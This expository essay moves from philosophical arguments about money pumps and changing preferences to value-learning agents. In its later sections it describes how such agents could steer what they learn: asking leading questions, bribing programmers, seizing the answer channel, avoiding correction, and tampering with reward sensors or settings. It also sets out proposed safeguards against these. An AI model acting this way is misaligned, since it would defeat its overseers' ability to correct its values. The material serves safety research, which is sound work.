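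Rabinowicz concludes that the arguments support only the advice that if you are going to decide things one at a time, you should have beliefs and preferences that make this safe. He thinks the arguments about choices over time are more compelling than the classic ones about simultaneous bets, because everyone leaves some decisions for later, whereas treating simultaneous bets separately requires artificially ignoring the other bets.

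Someone with cyclic preferences would follow this advice by removing the cycle. An agent whose values are going to change would have to keep them steady, which it can do only if it controls the change. Even then, it may lose more by protecting itself than it would by being exploited, as when it gives up a worthwhile class to avoid paying the dealer a small fee. Rabinowicz agrees that it would be unreasonable to avoid such losses no matter what the agent had to give up.

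Isaac Levi denies that the agent has done anything wrong. When a bookie offers several bets at once, the agent can refuse them all. But when the offers come at different times, it can only predict how it will respond to the later ones. So none of its choices is worse than another it could have made at that moment. Levi calls the loss a tax on the agent's preferences. He says that an agent that changed its preferences to avoid the tax would be like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

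Rabinowicz responds with a modified example in which the agent could settle the whole series at the start and would then keep to its decision, but never considers doing so. The agent can then refuse every bet, just as it could if the bets were simultaneous. Levi answers that an agent is irrational if it ignores any of its available options, whether or not it loses as a result. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because every option has more detailed versions that nobody considers.

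He suggests two weaker conditions. The options an agent considers should cover every possibility. If an option it considers is worse, whatever happens, than some other available option, the agent should also consider at least one such better option. An agent that takes offers one at a time can meet both conditions because it doesn't consider accepting every offer or refusing every offer, even though refusing them all is better than accepting them all.

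This defence suits a busy person who faces a stream of small offers. It is less convincing for an agent that uses backward induction, since that agent has already worked through the whole series. Even so, being exploitable doesn't show a fault in the agent's values. If it could settle everything today without losing anything and doesn't, its planning seems to be at fault. If it can't, Levi is right that it has passed up nothing it could have secured.

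### Options as present decisions

Hedden reaches a conclusion close to Levi's by asking what counts as an option. He first reconstructs the reasoning that makes the loss look irrational. The nobleman ought to sign the contract at 20, because he prefers signing no matter what he does later. He ought to donate at 60 for the same reason. But he ought not to do both, because at each age he would rather do neither. He can't follow all three judgements, so he is bound to do something he ought not to. If a rational person could never be in this position, the nobleman's preferences must be irrational.

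Hedden rejects the judgement that the nobleman ought not to do both. He is concerned with what someone ought to do given their own beliefs and desires. This kind of "ought" is supposed to guide people, give us grounds for criticising them, and help us predict what they will do if they are rational. Hedden argues that each of these purposes places the same conditions on an option:

- The agent must be able to do it.
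- The agent must believe that it can do it and that doing it is completely under its control.
- Which options the agent has must depend only on its present beliefs and desires.

He illustrates the conditions with a hiker who comes to a swollen creek and could get across but doubts it. It would be strange to call the hiker irrational for looking for another crossing. Now suppose the hiker has a double with exactly the same beliefs and desires who can't cross. If crossing were an option for only one of them, we might have to say that one ought to wade in and the other ought to go home, although things look the same to both.

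Hedden concludes that only decisions meet all three conditions. The hiker and the double can both decide to cross, whatever happens next. The nobleman can decide at 20 to carry out a series of actions, but the series itself is never one of his options. Whether he has been irrational depends on his decisions and what he believed when he made them.

| What he believes at 20 | What he decides | Was a decision irrational? |
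|---|---|---|
| He will do whatever he now decides, and he is right | Signs, and leaves the later donation open | Yes, because he could have ruled the later donation out |
| He will do whatever he now decides, but he is wrong | Signs and resolves never to give to the right, then reconsiders at 60 and donates | No |
| Nothing he decides now will affect what he does at 60 | Signs, then decides at 60 to donate | No |

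The nobleman makes the same two donations in every row, so the donations alone can't show that he is irrational. When two people betray each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, we don't usually call either of them, or the pair, irrational. Hedden thinks we should say the same about the nobleman's younger and older selves.

Hedden doesn't infer that every set of preferences is acceptable. Someone can't have more reason to want A than B, more reason to want B than C, and more reason to want C than A. If that's right, we can tell that cyclic preferences lack support without considering whether a trader could exploit them.

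Other preferences seem sensible even though they lead to foreseeable losses. In a case Hedden takes from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one after another. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell, and anyone who eats finitely many goes to heaven. No single slice makes the difference, so someone who likes apple has a reason to eat each one, but goes to hell if they act on all of those reasons. Gustafsson doesn't accept that cases with infinitely many offers discredit money-pump arguments in general. Hedden thinks that whether changes of preference are irrational depends on whether there is an independent argument against them.

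### Norms that hold across time

Hedden's reply is part of a broader view called time-slice rationality, on which every basic requirement of rationality concerns an agent at a single time. Doody (2019) opens *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* with an example that seems to count against this view. Someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back. They look foolish, but it is hard to say at which moment they broke a rule.

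A more extreme example is an agent whose tastes flip every hour for no reason and who pays for a swap each time. Time-slice rationality implies that we can't criticise this agent for its instability as long as it is coherent each hour and makes the best decision available at the time, an implication many people will find hard to accept.

The main reason for accepting it is the idea that rationality depends only on how things look to the agent now. What someone wanted last week isn't part of their present perspective unless they remember it, and a rule requiring people to carry out yesterday's plans can't help someone who has forgotten them.

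Jennifer Carr, who defends norms that govern beliefs across time, points out that someone can be blameless and still be irrational. A person who forgets their plan might have an excuse for not carrying it out without being fully rational. Hedden thinks we can't fairly criticise people for failing to do what they couldn't have known they should do, but this matters less if calling someone irrational isn't a way of blaming them.

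A defender of norms across time could therefore say that the nobleman violates one, although nobody should blame him for it. But the norm would not help him decide what to do. Even if he knew the norm at 20, he could see that refusing to sign would only make things worse by his own values. The same would be true of holding back at 60.

Doody leaves open whether such norms exist and tries to explain why they would seem to exist even if they didn't. He compares two game shows in which a contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home.

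In the first show, the contestant knows box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. They slightly prefer the beach, so they put the $50 voucher in B. Then they change their mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise and knows there is a five in six chance that the ranch holiday is in B. They put the voucher in B, learn that the ranch holiday is in A, and take A. Both contestants could have had the same holiday and the $50, but only the first seems irrational.

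The first contestant didn't foresee the change of mind, so their loss isn't exploitation by the strict standard. Doody's explanation also covers foreseen changes. People need partners whose behaviour they can predict, so each of us has come to want a flattering and believable story about ourselves. The first contestant could have hidden the change of mind by taking box B. When they take box A, they frustrate a desire they still have, which is a fault even by the standards of time-slice rationality. The second contestant can't hide anything, because the audience knows the odds and sees which box holds which prize.

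Doody admits that the evolutionary part of this explanation is speculative, although he cites a lot of psychological research on how much people care about seeming consistent. A harder problem is that an asocial alien who made the first contestant's choices, but didn't care how it looked to others, would also seem irrational. Doody suggests that we judge the alien as if it lived among us, because we call people irrational partly to press them to be predictable. That may be right, but a defender of norms across time could equally use the alien as evidence that the norms don't depend on anyone's wish to look good.

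### The standard by which an agent fails

A loss counts as a failure only if it leaves the agent with less of something the agent wants. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks what that thing is when someone has cyclic preferences. Her example is a tenant choosing between three apartments with the same rent.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
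| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. They choose B over A, switch to C, then pay the rental agency $25 to switch to A. We might say that they have failed by their own preferences, because they would rather have A without losing $25. But wherever they stopped, they would have missed something they preferred. If only their ranking of whole outcomes matters, ending up with A less $25 is no more of a failure than ending up with C.

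Thoma thinks the payment is a failure because the tenant wants money and has lost some for nothing. On this view, the tenant's choices must be judged by their more basic desires for things like money, space and a short commute. Preferences between whole outcomes can sum up those desires badly, so the tenant need not always follow them. This weakens the argument against cyclic preferences, which assumes that the tenant acts on their preferences at every step. Thoma concludes that the argument succeeds only against people who want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time.

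Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, shows that a ranking of outcomes can give more guidance if we apply it to a whole series of choices. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything that Y beats. Apartment A covers A less $25 because the tenant prefers A to A less $25 and to C, the only option that A less $25 beats. None of the three apartments covers another, so a rule against ending up with a covered option would forbid only the outcome in which the tenant loses money.

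This rule evaluates the series as a whole, so it conflicts with time-slice rationality. Thoma also thinks it leaves more basic desires as the final standard. Someone could mistakenly prefer an option that is worse than another in one respect and better in none, and acting on that preference would not make them rational.

Thoma's tenant has the same cyclic preferences throughout, whereas an agent whose values change may have an orderly ranking on each day, so either ranking could serve as a standard. Thoma's argument helps explain why exploitation requires a shared currency, since the agent must lose something it wants both before and after the change. But it doesn't settle whether the owner of the painting fails by paying the dealer 1 to stay away. The payment frustrates the owner's lasting desire for money but secures the painting, which the owner now wants more than that money. An agent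 that expects its tastes to change and doesn't mind may also lack the desire for stability that Thoma's argument relies on.

### Caring less about distant selves

Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about one's distant future, because we have fewer psychological connections to our distant selves than to our near ones. Arif Ahmed objects that caring less about it for this reason can make a person exploitable. The objection is also a problem for Pettigrew's view, which lets people give more weight to selves who are closer to them.

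Suppose someone weights each later self by the share of their present traits that it will keep. At 20 they have 100 traits. By 40 they will have kept 40 of these and gained 60 new ones. Between 40 and 60 they will lose only 10 traits, all of which they had at 20. At 20 they therefore give their 40-year-old self a weight of 0.4 and their 60-year-old self a weight of 0.3. At 40 they will give their 60-year-old self a weight of 0.9.

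Now suppose they can receive either 10 units of money at 40 or 12 units at 60, and each unit is worth 1 to the self who receives it.

| | 10 units at 40 | 12 units at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value judged at 20 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Value judged at 40 | 10 | 10.8 |

A naive person who starts with the claim to 12 units at 60 will pay 0.3 at 20 to exchange it for the 10 units at 40. At 40 they will pay 0.7 to change back. They will then hold the claim they started with, after spending 1 on fees.

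The reversal would disappear if their weight at 20 for their 60-year-old self were 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The 12 units would then be worth 4.32 at 20, and they would prefer them at both ages. More generally, let w(s, t) be the weight that someone gives at time s to their self at time t, with a weight of 1 for their present self. If tastes stay the same, their plans are consistent as long as

w(r, t) = w(r, s) × w(s, t)

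for any times r, s and t in that order. Discounting at a constant rate meets this condition, and so does giving every self equal weight. Weights based on surviving traits meet it only if people lose old and new traits in proportion. In the example, that would mean losing 4 of the 40 old traits and 6 of the 60 new ones. There is no reason to expect people to change so evenly.

If tastes change too, someone who uses Pettigrew's average can avoid reversals by never changing the weight they give each self. They then judge outcomes by a single utility function all their life. But a 60-year-old would have to give their teenage ambitions as much weight as they did at 15, which conflicts with favouring the selves they now resemble. They could still pay a hypnotist to make them love what they have, so consistency over time doesn't guarantee that someone is unexploitable by the strict standard.

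Pettigrew defends unequal weights by denying that exploitability implies irrationality. This fits his picture of a person as a group of selves who take turns making decisions. If each new chair of a committee gave more weight to the members they knew best, the committee might pay to reverse its decisions. We could criticise the arrangement without thinking that any chair had decided irrationally.

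The comparison doesn't excuse a chair who pays for a decision they know the next chair will reverse. The person in the example could have foreseen at 20 that they would change back at 40, so they had no good reason to pay the 0.3. They paid it because they planned naively, which was a mistake whatever we think of their weights.

A sophisticated person with the same weights would refuse that exchange, but could still lose in another way. Suppose they start with the claim to 10 units at age 40, and once they are 40 a trader will offer to exchange it for the 12 units at age 60. At age 20, they would pay the trader up to 0.4 to withhold the offer. Pettigrew's denial matters in cases like this, because the person has no better decision to make at 20.

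### Values, planning and luck

We can tell whether an agent has planned badly by checking, for each decision, whether another option had a better foreseeable result by the values the agent held at the time. The sculpture's owner plans badly if it accepts the dealer's first offer while knowing about the second. The nobleman plans badly if he could rule out the later donation but doesn't. The painting's owner doesn't plan badly when it pays 1 to keep the dealer away, because it expects to lose the painting otherwise.

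Criticising the agent's values requires evidence other than its loss. The painting's owner loses 1 when its tastes change, but the same change would cost it nothing if it could bind itself for free. The loss therefore depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its values. Hedden's argument against cyclic preferences applies before anyone trades, but preferring paintings today and sculptures tomorrow involves no similar contradiction. We might criticise someone for changing their tastes for no reason, but that criticism would be just as strong if they never met a dealer.

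If neither its values nor its planning is at fault, the agent may simply be unlucky in its later self. Hedden's discussion of weakness of will shows what else we should check. Someone declines an invitation to write a paper because they expect to procrastinate if they accept. Hedden thinks this is the right decision given what they expect, but that they may still be open to criticism:

- They may lack the ability to control their later selves, which could itself be a failure of rationality.
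- They may have poor evidence that they would procrastinate.
- They may have overcome the habit, and be misled by a record of procrastination for which only their past self deserves criticism.

If none of these applies, nobody has been irrational, even though accepting and then writing the paper would have been better.

Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard, emphasise the ability to form intentions and carry them out. If rationality requires this ability, an agent that can't control its later self has a defect of will and isn't merely unlucky. That seems plausible for someone who can't make themselves write a paper next month, but much less plausible for a 20-year-old who can't control what they will do at 60, when they will have different values.

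An agent that chose to change its values can less plausibly blame bad luck, although people tend to judge such agents more gently. Doody discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his sick mother. In Doody's version, the student joins the army, completes basic training and then goes home. He would have done better to stay with her from the start, but he doesn't seem irrational in the way the first game show contestant does.

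Doody offers three reasons for this. The student's decision matters far more than a choice of holiday, months pass before he changes his mind, and the decision helps determine what kind of person he becomes. Someone who has changed a great deal wants a flattering story about their new self, and may be happy to disown the old one.

These reasons explain our leniency better than they justify it. An agent that brings about its own change of values makes an extra decision, which we can judge like any other. Suppose someone offers the nobleman money to take the government post that would make him a rightist. If the offer is worth less, by his present values, than what he will lose by converting, and he accepts because he vaguely hopes to hold back at 60, he is planning badly and can't blame his later self. If it is worth more, he is right, by his present values, to accept, and the money he later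 wastes is a loss he knew about and accepted.

Someone who can't predict how a choice will change them can't foresee a particular loss in this way. But they may know they are leaving later decisions to a future self with unfamiliar values. Before they choose, they can at least ask how much of their money that future self will control.

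## Agents that can steer what values they learn

The designers of an artificial agent can choose the rule by which its values will change, which people can seldom do for their own values. Because it is hard to write down everything such an agent should care about, many researchers want it to learn its values from people. A value-learning agent is uncertain which utility function is correct and updates on evidence, such as its programmers' answers to its questions. If it acts while still learning, it can influence that evidence.

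*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses how value learning could go wrong when an agent can influence what it learns. An agent that understood its programmers well could ask whichever one was likely to give the answer it wanted, or wait until they were tired. It could also ask leading questions, offer bribes, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Whether it would gain from this depends on how it judges the prospect of learning.

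### Cake or Death

In Armstrong's main example, an agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that gives 1 for each cake and one that gives 1 for each death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which utility function is correct, and their answer will resolve its uncertainty.

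If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because it values them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake at only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking a cake or causing three deaths. In the first version of the example, the agent judges these later actions by its present values, so asking is worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead used the values it would hold after hearing the answer, the cake would be worth 1 and the deaths 3, so asking would be worth 2 on average.

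The agent's present opinions already support the figure of 2, because it trusts its programmers and so thinks that if they answer "cake", cake is correct. Valuing the cake at 0.5 ignores this. A traveller would make the same mistake if they planned to take an umbrella only when the forecast was bad, but judged how useful it would be by the chance of rain they estimated before seeing the forecast.

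An agent that reasons like this would sacrifice up to 0.5 to stop its programmers from answering. Its choices would then form a dominated sequence, because hearing the answer for free and causing three deaths anyway would be better by both utility functions. The owner of the painting did the same when it paid the dealer to stay away.

Armstrong calls this version of the problem "naive" and the next one "sophisticated", but these names don't correspond to naive and sophisticated planning. The agent in the "naive" version predicts what it will do after each answer and judges the result by its present values, as a sophisticated planner does.

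*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes how an agent that judged this way, always using its current beliefs about the correct utility function, would have a different goal after each new piece of evidence. To keep its future selves working towards its current goal, the agent would avoid learning and, in the extreme case, remove its own ability to learn.

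Armstrong's solution to the first problem is to choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

Here e is the agent's evidence so far, w is a way the world might turn out, and C(u) is the claim that the utility function u is correct. Because w includes any answer the agent receives, an agent using this formula judges the cake by the values that fit the answer "cake".

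In the second version, the agent uses this formula but has worked out from earlier evidence that its programmers will say "cake". The inference doesn't change its values, which stay evenly split until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1, and if it doesn't, it will cause three deaths, which it will still value at 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer.

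The agent would be too keen to ask if cakes were the easier option. Suppose it can bake three cakes or cause one death. It will bake three cakes whether or not it asks, but it will value them at 3 if it has heard the answer and at 1.5 if it hasn't. It would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to hear an answer it already knows. If that loss counts under both utility functions, this is also a dominated sequence, because the agent could have baked the same cakes without the loss.

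These two errors resemble the hypnotist's two sales to the art owner. No fixed weighting of present and future values protected the owner from both sales, but a value-learning agent may be able to avoid both errors, because its values are supposed to change only when it learns something.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong proposes that no action should change the probability that the agent expects to give to any utility function. For every utility function u and action a,

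E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. Asking can still move the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the average stays at 0.5. If the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already be certain that cake is correct. It will bake the cake whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid the answer or pay for it.

Armstrong bases the rule on ordinary learning about facts and notes that it is close to van Fraassen's Reflection. According to *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, the rule is roughly the weaker version of Arntzenius's Desire Reflection. Hedden's nobleman had no reason to follow a rule like this, because he didn't think his older self would know better. But the designers of a value-learning agent have a reason to build it in, because they intend the answers the agent receives to be evidence.

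Everitt and Hutter turn the rule into a limit on what an agent may do. In their example, a chess-playing agent learns which results are good from a reward signal of −1, 0 or 1. It can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also tamper with its reward sensor. Both of its possible utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one, which has a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the other assigns 1.

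An unconstrained agent will lose on purpose and set the sensor to always report 1. Only the wrong utility function gives a loss a reward of 1, so the agent becomes certain of that function and scores 1 instead of the 0 it would get from the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe match those it should expect given its beliefs about the utility functions. Under those beliefs, a loss has only a 1/3 probability of earning 1. Setting the sensor would make that reward certain, so the agent may not do it. The agent then values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

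Everitt and Hutter prove that every action that passes this test conserves expected ethics. The designers don't have to list every form of tampering, which would be very hard. But they need to give the agent beliefs about utility functions that agree with its predictions of honest rewards, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. The proof covers only an agent that acts once.

Armstrong found that conservation of expected ethics isn't enough when statements combine facts and values. Suppose an agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can make three of one (the easy option) or one of the other (the hard option), and will learn which is easy before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will make three of the easy option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard option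 is right. It would then make one of those, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask.

The rule allows this because the agent is still equally likely to conclude that cake or death is correct. But asking does affect what it will conclude in each case. If cakes turn out to be easy, asking lowers the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover every fact h:

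E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

Under the stronger rule, the agent must already think that death is correct if cakes are easy, and that cakes are correct if death is easy. So it will choose the hard option whether or not it asks.

*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* gives two more alarming examples of what the original rule allows. An agent that learns from people's answers could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other. Or the robot could find out what they were going to say and rewire them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither plan changes the expected result. The stronger rule forbids both plans, provided h can be a fact about what people would have said if the robot had left them alone.

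Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that follows the stronger rule. He also suspected the rule might be too strict to be useful unless designers restricted which facts it covered. He turned instead to making an agent indifferent to changes in its values.

### When a fact settles the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues return to the problem with more general definitions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). A reward function assigns a number to each complete history of an agent's actions and observations. An environment determines how likely each observation is after each action. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function after each complete history.

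In their example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask only one parent and adopt the reward function that parent recommends. It will earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's, because banking rewards are easier to get. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what it believes about how each parent would answer.

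| What the child believes | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to favour either career, whatever the other thinks | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent can discover it but can't change it. Formally, there must be some assignment η of reward functions to environments such that, for every reward function R and history h,

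P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Here ρ is the learning process, μ is an environment and ξ is the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. In the first row of the table, the agent needs to discover what both parents think, and either parent can reveal it.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected result of learning. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the history h. The sum

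Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

must then be the same for every policy π that the agent could follow from any point h_m onwards. This is close to Armstrong's original rule. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The process in the second row is also unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks.

However, no fact about the parents could make the second process uninfluenceable. Consider an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that banking is correct in every environment it might be in, including this one, so banking must be correct here. But if the child asks the father, the same reasoning implies that medicine must be correct here. Both can't be true, so the child's choice of parent partly determines which career it concludes is correct.

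In the third row, the child knows in advance how each parent would answer, so it determines its career entirely by choosing which parent to ask.

### Paying for the easier values

Armstrong and colleagues turn the third case into a sure loss by adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function | The one the child will adopt |
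|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both reward functions. But the child judges each option by the reward function it would have after taking that option, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. She could charge it anything up to 9. The art owner made the same kind of purchase when it paid the hypnotist to make it love its sculpture.

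Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, by every reward function the agent might learn, everything that could follow from the first is worse than anything that could follow from the second. The agent in their results chooses the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

This is the reward the agent expects, measured by the reward function it ends up with. Their Proposition 6 states that if the learning process is unriggable, such an agent never sacrifices reward with certainty.

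The proof starts by supposing that the agent chooses a policy whose best result is below the worst result of another policy under every reward function. For each reward function, one can then pick a benchmark between those two results, and do so in such a way that the benchmark for a mixture of reward functions is the same mixture of their benchmarks. The better policy scores above the average benchmark for the reward functions the agent might learn by following it, while the chosen policy scores below the corresponding average. Because the learning process is unriggable, the expected reward function is the same under both policies, and so is the average benchmark. The better policy therefore has the higher value of V, so the agent would have chosen it, which contradicts the supposition.

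If each parent is equally likely to favour either career, asking the mother is worth (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 on average and asking the father is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child asks the father and avoids the penalty.

Riggable processes don't always lead to a loss. Without the penalty, the child in the third case asks the mother and loses nothing, because both options are worth 10 by the banker's reward function and 1 by the doctor's. But by Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the structure of the process, including which evidence leads to which reward function, but changes what the reward functions reward. It must preserve mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

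One direction of the theorem follows from Proposition 6, since relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable. For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point at which the agent can change the expected result by choosing one action instead of another. They then replace the reward functions with ones that all give 1 more after the second action than after the first, and 0 if the agent takes neither.

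In the child's case, the first action is asking the mother and the second is asking the father. The banker's new reward function gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while the doctor's gives −1 and 0. The child will adopt the banker's function and score 1 if it asks the mother, or adopt the doctor's and score 0 if it asks the father. So it asks the mother, although asking the father scores 1 more under both functions.

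The theorem shows that designers who know only that a process is riggable can't rule out a sure loss. It doesn't imply that the agent will lose anything with the reward functions its designers gave it, because the relabelling in the proof can replace them with completely different ones. Armstrong and colleagues define a relabelling as one-to-one, but this one also puts every reward function on a single line, which can erase differences between them. To find out whether a sure loss will occur, designers have to look at the actual rewards.

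### Reversing the lesson

An agent with an unriggable process can still defeat the purpose of learning. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in chess. After heads, it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

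The swap leaves the two reward functions equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent learns the opposite of the side the coin was meant to assign it, so it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, the agent would score about 0.5 by trying to win, but it can score nearly 1 by swapping and then losing.

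As long as the swap is free, the agent suffers no sure loss. If someone charges 0.4 for it, the agent will still pay, since a score of nearly 0.6 is better than 0.5. But if it had kept its money, left the reward functions alone and lost on purpose, it would have been better off by 0.4 under both reward functions, whichever way the coin landed. The agent's choices therefore form a dominated sequence. Proposition 6 doesn't rule this out because it compares all the possible outcomes of one policy with all those of the other, and each reward function assigns different values to a loss as white and a loss as black.

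An uninfluenceable process does prevent this. The definition implies that in each environment, the probability of each reward function is the same whatever the agent does. A policy that is worse than another in every environment and by every reward function therefore has a lower V, so the agent won't choose it. Armstrong's stronger rule also forbids the swap, because if the coin is going to land heads, swapping changes which reward function the agent will adopt. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* similarly describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given any background information about the universe.

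Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes can be hard to tell apart by observing an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. In the matching process for the child whose parents answer independently, the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would recommend banking. If they would disagree, it is half the banker's plus half the doctor's. A child that asks the mother and hears "banker" could be in either environment, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly the banker's. The child's behaviour is then consistent with learning a fact, but the fact is about reward functions that nobody intended.

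An agent may learn the wrong thing even from a process that is uninfluenceable from the start. *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that can ask whether to cook or wash, either of an adult or of an infant who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do what the infant says" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". A process that teaches the agent nothing is also uninfluenceable.

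### Learning what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope:

- If the agent must follow what someone wrote an hour ago, it can only find out what that was.
- If it must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own reward function.
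- If it must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned it on, it gains nothing by writing in it.

The third instruction is counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened. To build a learning process from it, the designers choose a default policy π for the agent. For each environment μ, they ask what histories this policy would lead to and which reward functions the original process would then have learned:

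P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The agent then acts however it likes, but judges the results by these reward functions. If the default for the child is to ask the mother, the correct career is the one she would recommend. This is a fact about her, so asking the father can't change it. A child that already knows she would say banker doesn't need to give up 1 to ask her.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. A sack of money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's. Taking either item ends the run, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function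 is the average of the two.

Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one whose default was to walk to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup. The table shows the rewards of the policies the agents learned.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's reward |
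|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, equally likely on either | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer that is already certain, because it can't count the money at its full value until it has heard her. Going straight to the money would earn 0.4 more under both reward functions, so the agent's choices form a dominated sequence. It behaves like the agent that gives up reward to hear "cake" when cakes are easy to make.

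In the second row, the agent avoids both parents, much as the agent in the second version of Cake or Death avoided its programmers. The money would be worth nothing to it if it asked, but it can count the money at half its value if it stays uncertain. Taking the money is best by the banker's reward function, so the sequence isn't dominated, but the agent gets a negative reward by the reward function that both parents would recommend.

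The standard agent in the third row asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then earns −0.3 when scored by her answer. The counterfactual agent takes two more turns to get the mother's answer and, scored by that answer, earns about twice as much as the standard agent.

The setup has only 36 states, and all these rewards can be worked out by hand, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often larger systems would behave like this. It does show that an agent can learn these policies without understanding manipulation or having a general wish to avoid questions. An ordinary learning algorithm finds them because they score well.

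### What the counterfactual requires

Much of the designers' judgement goes into choosing the default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have counted as correct, and the standard agent would have looked better in the third row. The construction stops the agent from influencing the standard, but the designers still have to decide which standard to use.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set out further requirements in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. A standard agent can avoid the user, or reach the settings and change them so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward. The counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have corrected the mistake if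 it had followed a safe default policy of going to the user and staying there, so it collects diamonds.

To make this prediction, the agent must have learned how the user makes corrections, and that process must work the same way in the actual world as in the imagined one where the agent follows the default. The prediction can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. For example, if the user learns something important because of what the agent actually did and changes the instructions, the counterfactual agent may keep serving the wishes the user would have had if they hadn't learned it.

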